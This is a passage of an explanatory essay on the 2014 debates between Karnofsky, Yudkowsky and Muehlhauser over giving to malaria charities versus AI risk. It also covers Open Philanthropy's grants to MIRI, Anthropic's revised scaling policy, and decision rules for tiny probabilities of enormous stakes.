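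The paper partly supports both men. "Minimize existential risk" is a standard for comparing actions, and a malaria charity could in principle meet it. But Bostrom also wrote in its abstract that standard utilitarians "ought to focus all their efforts" on safety. He discussed where a person is best placed to contribute only for utilitarians who care mainly about people who exist or will exist, not about lives that could have been created, so readers could easily miss that every donor faces the same question.

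Karnofsky gave three reasons for supporting the Against Malaria Foundation. Healthier and richer people may make the world better able to withstand a catastrophe. Saving lives now is good even if nobody can tell what will matter to the far future. And recommending the charity had helped GiveWell gain the influence to work on other things. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser thought that if the foundation ever mattered on a galactic scale, it would be because it had helped GiveWell. Karnofsky accepted that the foundation's effect on resilience was small compared with the influence MIRI hoped to have, and that people who expected to have such influence should choose something else, but he wasn't sure an ordinary donor could have it.

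The point about GiveWell's influence has little to do with malaria. Karnofsky said GiveWell began with charities of this kind because they had plenty of data, and another well-measured cause might have worked as well. His argument from ignorance is stronger, but it weakens as a donor learns more about particular risks.

### Would faster growth make the world safer?

Saving lives and reducing poverty also help economies grow, and MIRI was not sure that this growth was good. Muehlhauser said that AGI research is easier to divide among many people than Friendly AI research, which depends more on steps that must be done in order. A richer world can pay for more researchers, so growth may speed up AGI research more than Friendly AI research.

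An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years of perfectly divisible work, and that Friendly AI takes 30 years of sequential steps, however many people work on it. With 20 AI researchers, AGI takes 50 years, and the safety work is ready 20 years before it. If growth doubles the number of AI researchers to 40, AGI takes 25 years, and the safety work is ready five years too late.

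The example depends on its numbers. If the sequential work took 20 years, it would be ready in either case. The example also simplifies research, since AI development has steps that must wait for earlier results, and extra people could try several approaches to Friendly AI at once. MIRI's argument requires only the weaker claim that safety research gains less from extra people than AI research does, but neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser gave much evidence for this. MIRI reported that they were much more sure that an intelligence explosion was possible than that growth was harmful, and that Yudkowsky felt uneasy even suggesting that it was.

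Karnofsky argued that faster general progress brings protective technologies sooner as well as dangerous ones. Because more people work on protection than on causing harm, he thought that speeding everything up would give the "bad guys" less time to get lucky. He compared progress to a giant wave that people should push, and MIRI's concern to worrying about one fish the wave was carrying. He conceded that his argument does not hold for someone who has identified a specific risk, has a plan to deal with it and needs time to carry it out, which was how MIRI saw its own position.

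Yudkowsky thought the argument also failed more generally, and gave biotechnology as an example. In his experience, nobody invests much in prevention until something has gone badly wrong, and then the research takes years. Suppose ten people in a basement make a virus that gets out of control. If biotechnology has advanced slowly, the first such accident is more likely to be small, and the public outcry leads to better defences before the next one. If it has advanced quickly, the first accident is worse and the next one comes sooner. Muehlhauser added that making a bomb or a virus is easier than building a defence against it.

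Karnofsky found this interesting and said he would think about it. He replied that people were already trying to build defences without waiting for an outcry, and that a richer and more peaceful world would handle all such dangers better. His argument assumes that protection speeds up along with everything else, but Yudkowsky's example shows that it may not if governments act only after a disaster.

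Yudkowsky wondered whether their different views of AI explained the whole disagreement, and Karnofsky thought this was possible. Karnofsky believed that AGI, if it came, was overwhelmingly likely to be good. Yudkowsky said that even if he controlled GiveWell, he would not devote it entirely to existential risk. He guessed that AI safety research could usefully absorb only about $10 million a year.

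### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky had come to advocate funding work on AI risk. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) summarises his reasons, and *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* gives a fuller account. He had assumed that AI experts did not endorse MIRI because they had strong counterarguments, and tool AI was his best guess at what those were. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found them largely uninterested in MIRI's concerns, but not necessarily for any concrete reason.

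Karnofsky was most surprised by the reception of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it drew a lot of favourable attention, and he saw no AI researcher answer it with anything like his tool argument. He decided that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, and now thought it might make agents easier to build than tools.

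Karnofsky also partly withdrew his claim about track records. While reading about philanthropy and science, he found more people than he had expected who had been right about important things mainly by reasoning. One was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women. Karnofsky also thought earlier futurists had been accurate enough that long-term forecasting was not futile. These were impressions from his reading, and he admitted he had not kept good records.

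The January 2014 conversation had helped convince Karnofsky that MIRI's staff did not rely on tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. But he still endorsed most of what he had said in it about ordinary charity. He rejected the claim that nobody who cares about future generations can rationally give to GiveWell's top charities, and he thought those charities were a highly defensible choice for people with little time to investigate.

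### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy, the successor to GiveWell Labs, made four grants for MIRI's general support, totalling about $14.6 million.

| Year | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years |

The 2016 grant was MIRI's largest up to then (MIRI 2016), but it came with an unflattering review. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had its four technical advisers examine them. Two of the advisers, Amodei and Steinhardt, had argued with Yudkowsky in October 2013. Eight outside academics also took part in the review, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its relevance to safety.

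The reviewers generally considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper on formal proofs earned praise. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, a criticism that has held up.

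MIRI had predicted that, without much more time for discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the review was weak evidence against the research, but a funder also had no easy way to find out whether the research was good.

Because of these doubts, Open Philanthropy decided not to give MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It still gave some money because it was unsure of its own judgement and few others worked on the problem. It credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the difficulty of giving AI the right values, and hoped it would bring more people into the field. But it also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject.

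A review by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety strongly influenced Open Philanthropy's much larger grant to MIRI in 2017. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* reports that the review was very positive about "logical induction", MIRI's work on assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a better case that the research might be extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement.

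A committee set the size of Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to MIRI by combining its members' judgements, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. It did the same in 2020. MIRI (2020) expected the 2020 grant and what remained of the 2019 grant to cover about 60% of its budget for two years. The 2020 grant included $1.46 million through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

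Open Philanthropy made the grants in case it had misjudged MIRI's unusual work on a problem it now considered very important. The grants do not show that Karnofsky had come to accept MIRI's research plan.

### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to an editor's note on *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, and later joined Anthropic. There he led development of a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic released the new version on 24 February 2026 and argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. It also said that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since admitting it could trigger very costly safety measures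 or even a pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised Anthropic for dropping many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky had advocated the change, but he was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. He defended the new policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that things might be different if there were strong political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required, but that there was none. He had been more hopeful about this in 2013. He also agreed that the decisions could not be left to the companies.

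Readers argued at length with Karnofsky in the Less Wrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that his writing on such commitments had always aimed at regulation rather than voluntary pauses, and had generally discussed escape clauses in case competitors did not follow suit. Another commenter thought Anthropic could help create the missing political will by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. A third complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the money Karnofsky stood to gain, through his wife, when Anthropic went public.

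## How much weight should very large, uncertain stakes get?

In the last third of the January 2014 conversation, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed a problem behind their dispute over malaria nets. Someone comparing causes may have to choose between a modest, well-understood benefit and an enormous one that rests on guesswork. They disagreed about how much the size of the speculative benefit should count.

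This problem comes from the N lives hypothesis, which Karnofsky stated at the start of the meeting. It holds that securing the far future is worth about as much as saving N lives now, where N is astronomically large. In the transcript by Muehlhauser and colleagues, he suggested something like 10^50 for N. Yudkowsky said he valued creating a life less than saving one, but not ten times less. That correction hardly matters here, since even a tenth of 10^50 is 10^49.

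A number this large can determine the result of a comparison on its own. Suppose one charity is certain to save 1,000 lives and another has a 10^-20 chance of securing a future worth 10^50 lives. The second has an expected value of 10^-20 × 10^50 = 10^30 lives. If its chance of success is a billion times smaller, the expected value is still 10^21 lives. The first charity comes out ahead only if the chance is below 10^-47, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely.

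In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), Karnofsky criticised a common way of estimating the small probability. A donor has no idea whether a gift will save 10^50 lives, feels it would be overconfident to put the chance below one in a million, and concludes that the gift is worth at least 10^44 lives. The donor has gone from confusion to near-certainty about a very surprising conclusion. The method also can't work for every claim, because two million mutually exclusive possibilities, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would have a total probability of 2.

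### Weighing rival models

One of Karnofsky's colleagues at GiveWell thought that donors could not affect the far future and should deal with suffering now. Karnofsky took this view seriously, along with the view that a donor might help save a huge number of lives. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, the second view outweighs the first because the number is so large. Karnofsky gave the two "closer to equal weight". He would let a larger number dominate only when he understood the subject and the estimate was robust, meaning that learning more probably wouldn't change it much.

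Yudkowsky compared this to Bostrom's parliamentary model, which was proposed for people unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that Bostrom would extend the idea to rival models of the world. In both approaches, a theory doesn't get more votes just because it implies higher stakes. But delegates can bargain, so those who care most about the far future could give way on malaria in return for money for AI safety. Karnofsky's approach has no such trading, and it also reduces the weight of a world model that is plausible but shaky.

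He defended the approach at length in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). "Sequence thinking" puts every consideration into one calculation and accepts the result, while "cluster thinking" looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones. His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% for various doubts, leaving one part in 8,000. Space research still wins if it first looked more than 2,000 times better, which it easily could with numbers like N. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of space research, and the vaccine charity's better management, track record and expert support as points against it.

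Karnofsky also described a simple mathematical version. Each model gives an action an expected value *e*, and *u* measures how far that value might move if someone improved the model. If the errors are independent and follow normal distributions, multiplying the distributions together gives a combined estimate of

sum of (*e*/*u*²) ÷ sum of (1/*u*²), over all the models.

Suppose we estimate from familiar evidence that an action will save 10 lives, with an uncertainty of 5, and from a speculative argument that it will save a million, with an uncertainty of ten million. The combined estimate is barely above 10. If the speculative estimate's uncertainty falls to 1,000, the combined estimate rises to about 35, and if it falls to 5, the combined estimate is about 500,000.

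This calculation treats the models as separate measurements of one quantity, like two thermometers in the same room. But if exactly one of the models is right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected value is the plain average, about 500,000 lives, however uncertain the speculative model is. The choice between "donors can affect a vast future" and "donors can't" looks more like this second case. Karnofsky said his model might be badly flawed. Although expected value is a mean, he used medians in his detailed example because the means came out unrealistically high. He thought his general points held for means too, but he had not built an example to show it.

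Karnofsky's informal arguments are more convincing. A long calculation goes badly wrong if it leaves out a single unlikely condition. Successful forecasting systems combine several models, and if one model differs from the rest by a factor of 10^10, the most likely explanation is a coding error. A drunk person who thinks of a reason to jump from a height should distrust it, however good it seems. But he also thought that the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and exposes assumptions to criticism. He admitted that he had underrated several important arguments, including those about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying, because he had not realised how much research was behind them.

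### The lottery ticket

Yudkowsky thought that weighing voices by probability would protect people from Pascal's mugging, but might go wrong if everyone did it. He imagined a lottery ticket that pays its holder $1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing someone else $1 million. The expected harm is $10, so each ticket causes a net loss of $9 on average. An altruist who considers only how likely each outcome is would accept the ticket, since 99.999% of the time it harms nobody. But if a million altruists each take one, they gain $1 million and cause about ten losses, totaling $10 million.

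Karnofsky disagreed that he would take the ticket, and said that part of the answer was the difference between robust and non-robust probabilities. He gave a fuller answer in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. He wanted to be someone who would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would refuse to give $1 to a stranger on the street who claimed he could save N lives with it. The lottery ticket's odds are known, so he would count the million-dollar loss in full and turn the ticket down.

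That deals with the ticket, but real catastrophes rarely come with known odds. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if people were sometimes right about unlikely disasters. Karnofsky answered that letting different views negotiate did not mean ignoring such risks, and he thought it fine for some people to specialise in them completely. He was more worried about everyone following the view with the biggest number, which could encourage fanaticism and make it easier to justify stealing money to give to charity.

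Yudkowsky also thought that GiveWell was stuck in an "unhappy medium" between proper decision theory and naive charity. He argued that if donors should care more about probability than scale, they could forget about bed nets and help the person in front of them, where they can see the result. Karnofsky replied that much of his method consisted of not doing stupid things, whether or not he could formalise why they were stupid. Yudkowsky said he taught the same principle. MIRI reported that every explicit rule the three men considered seemed to have problems.

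Yudkowsky wasn't much troubled by the problem of small chances of enormous outcomes in the case of AI, because he put the danger above 50%. He therefore can't fairly be accused of worrying about AI only because the stakes were enormous. But a danger can be very likely while one donor's chance of preventing it is tiny, so his estimate doesn't show what a gift would achieve. Karnofsky also had little reason to regard the estimate as robust.

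### What an outsider should do

In emails over the following weeks (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser 2014), Karnofsky said he would not name a probability for the colonisation of the stars because he had "no clue" what it was. He wasn't confident enough to say that the astronomical argument had only a 10^-10 chance of being correct, but he did not think this obliged him to act on the argument.

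Karnofsky compared himself to a good dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend a week doing whatever would help Africa most. Leaving aside the option of earning money to donate, he would tell the dentist to spend the week on dentistry. He thought arguments like MIRI's resembled get-rich-quick schemes, which a sensible person can reject without finding the mistake. He expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI than like a malaria charity, but he didn't know which opportunity that was, and he thought the malaria charity was better than a random guess.

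Yudkowsky called this kind of doubt "epistemic despair" and gave his own views in 2009 as an example. He had suspected then that economists understood the economy too poorly for their policies to do any good. By 2014 he believed that if the White House and the Federal Reserve had shared his doubts and done nothing, the United States would have been in another Great Depression. Karnofsky replied that what is rational depends on who is deciding. He said the Federal Reserve should have acted, but that if someone had put the Yudkowsky of 2009 in charge, Yudkowsky should have handed control back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke.

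The reply works because the Federal Reserve already had experts. Yudkowsky thought hardly anyone was trying to solve AI risk, so there was nobody to leave the problem to. Karnofsky suspected the relevant experts might exist but be very hard to find, perhaps at Google or the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

### What future lives are worth

N depends on how many people there will be and how much each extra life is worth. In January Yudkowsky thought it obvious that most of the value would lie beyond the solar system if things went moderately well, just as most of a person's meals don't come from any one restaurant. Karnofsky mentioned the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilisations if spreading through a galaxy is feasible. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he knew of nothing in physics that would stop people from using the material of other stars. Karnofsky had the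 impression that smart technical people would disagree, but said he would easily change his mind if they didn't.

He was less sure how to value the extra lives. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it, where the dirt was the suffering that exists now. He very much wanted the dirt cleaned off. Making the painting bigger might also improve it, but he suspected that the benefit would level off. A vastly larger happy civilisation might be only three times as valuable as a happy civilisation of seven billion people.

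Yudkowsky tried to show that Karnofsky already valued a larger painting, meaning a world with more life in it. He imagined a common chemical that causes painless fatal heart attacks, and supposed that cleaning it up would let people in the future live longer. Longer lives add more life to the world, so anyone who values them seems to value size. Karnofsky replied that lifespans had only doubled so far, and that he might feel differently about multiplying them by a hundred. Yudkowsky said that somebody who didn't care about longer lives would struggle to explain support for deworming charities, but Karnofsky answered that deworming improves the quality of life. The argument shows at most that some extra life is valuable, which Karnofsky accepted. He thought a flourishing population a thousand times today's would be worth more than saving everyone now alive, and doubted only that the value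 kept growing in proportion all the way up to N.

Thought experiments rarely changed Karnofsky's mind. He said that when one seemed to expose a contradiction in his values, he often kept both beliefs and denied that they conflicted. Muehlhauser found thought experiments more useful because his values at age ten had come from his family and evolution, with almost no deliberation.

Yudkowsky pointed out that a donor to the local symphony could use the same defence. If asked to support deworming instead, the donor could refuse to add up benefits across strangers and dismiss any thought experiment that made this look wrong. Karnofsky agreed that the cases were parallel. He said the case for helping Africa had been strong enough to change his mind because it rested on data, expert opinion and what he had seen there himself. He wasn't totally sure that the symphony's donors were wrong, or that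 MIRI was. Yudkowsky doubted that other people could make decisions this way, and said that if Karnofsky could visit an intergalactic civilisation, he would see at once how valuable it was. Karnofsky expected that in ten years he would know what was wrong with that argument.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at GiveWell, joined a second email exchange later in 2014. He had defended the claim in the title of his 2013 dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He told Karnofsky that one could accept this claim without believing that creating a life is as good as saving one, or even a fixed fraction as good. For example, badly managed climate change or a flawed AI might make the future 1% worse forever without changing how many people lived in it. If enough people lived in that future, the loss could outweigh any benefit confined to the present.

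Beckstead developed this argument in the Global Priorities Project's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The choice also changes who is born, so the people who live later can't complain that they would otherwise have been better off. Most people still think the community should have conserved its resources. Beckstead added that improving the lives of N times as many people is N times as important. In terms of Karnofsky's painting, Beckstead was asking how much it matters to keep a very large canvas clean if it will exist anyway. A commenter objected that the reasons for multiplying by N in ordinary cases may not apply when N is astronomical.

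Karnofsky accepted much of Beckstead's point, but thought it favoured making people richer and more capable in general, which could include providing malaria nets. When Yudkowsky asked how the nets would make the distant future 1% better, Karnofsky guessed that a 1% better Earth might handle the arrival of something like advanced AI 1% better. He said he had not thought about this much.

He also suggested that people could do without N. He thought that valuing the prevention of extinction at five times the world's current population would lead to most of the same conclusions. Beckstead first replied that disaster refuges would then be an obviously bad investment, but he changed his mind after doing the calculation. Beckstead assumed a population of 10 billion, a 1% risk of doom and a $1 billion refuge that removes a thousandth of that risk. The refuge would save the equivalent of 50 billion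 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. He doubted that real refuges would be so effective, but the result depends on how well they work and hardly at all on the number of stars.

Karnofsky took a similar position that July in *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014). He broadly accepted that people may do most of their good through effects on later generations, and he saw no obvious flaw in Bostrom's argument about astronomical numbers. But he gave the argument limited weight because it relied on speculation about the distant future. He also thought that valuing the future enormously might lead to similar actions as valuing it a lot.

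### Dividing the money

Karnofsky's way of weighing models later influenced how Open Philanthropy divided its money. In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, he used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving, and explained why Open Philanthropy put significant resources behind several worldviews.

His main example was chickens. A malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages gave a hen the equivalent of an extra year of life for about one cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Even a 1% chance that hens matter that much makes the campaigns 100 times better in expectation, so one debatable belief could determine where all the money goes.

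Karnofsky's first answer relied on diminishing returns. Suppose that one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and that giving a worldview ten times the money achieves only twice as much. If a tenth of the money does 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, putting all of it into the best worldview yields 10 units, and splitting it evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14. But if the best worldview is 1,000 times as good, concentrating the money yields 2,000 units and splitting it yields only 1,009. Karnofsky acknowledged that this argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, which is what the N lives hypothesis implies.

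He therefore added an argument from fairness. If people with different values made an agreement before knowing which of them would be rich, they might well agree that whoever got the money would spend some of it on everyone's most important causes. The rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others would gain far more. This argument resembles Bostrom's parliament, and it avoids comparing the size of each side's claims. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a newer explanation of the policy, goes further. The organisation generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that it will not maximise its impact by any single standard.

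### Reckless and timid theories

Philosophers have since shown why the three men could not find a rule without problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it lets a big enough prize make up for almost any loss of probability. Someone following such a theory would give up a certain 100 more years of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer life, and would almost certainly die at once. Under a timid theory, even a slightly lower probability is sometimes not worth accepting, however much better the prize. Someone following a timid theory might prefer some chance of saving a certain number of lives to a 0.1% smaller chance of saving more, no matter how many more.

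It is hard to avoid both recklessness and timidity. Suppose someone with a guaranteed benefit is offered a series of trades, each of which cuts the chance of getting the prize by 0.1% but makes the prize enormously better. Each trade looks worth taking, but after about 27,600 of them the chance of getting anything is one in a trillion. Accepting every trade is reckless, and stopping at any point, however good the next prize is, is timid. The only alternative is to deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Yudkowsky had posed a similar puzzle in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, where a being called Omega keeps offering a far longer life in return for a slightly lower chance of survival.

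Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that a person who treats very small probabilities as zero will refuse every bet on the neglected possibility, however good the terms. Karnofsky's approach avoids that mistake, since he limited the influence of shaky arguments without declaring their conclusions nearly impossible.

The paradox still applies to him, because it takes the probabilities as given. Karnofsky was willing to pay for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives. Beckstead took this to mean that, for any N, a 1/N chance of saving N lives is about as good as saving one. That makes Karnofsky reckless whenever the odds are known. His painting analogy makes him timid about creating extra people, because if their value levels off as their number grows, then past some point adding more can't make up for even a slightly lower chance of success.
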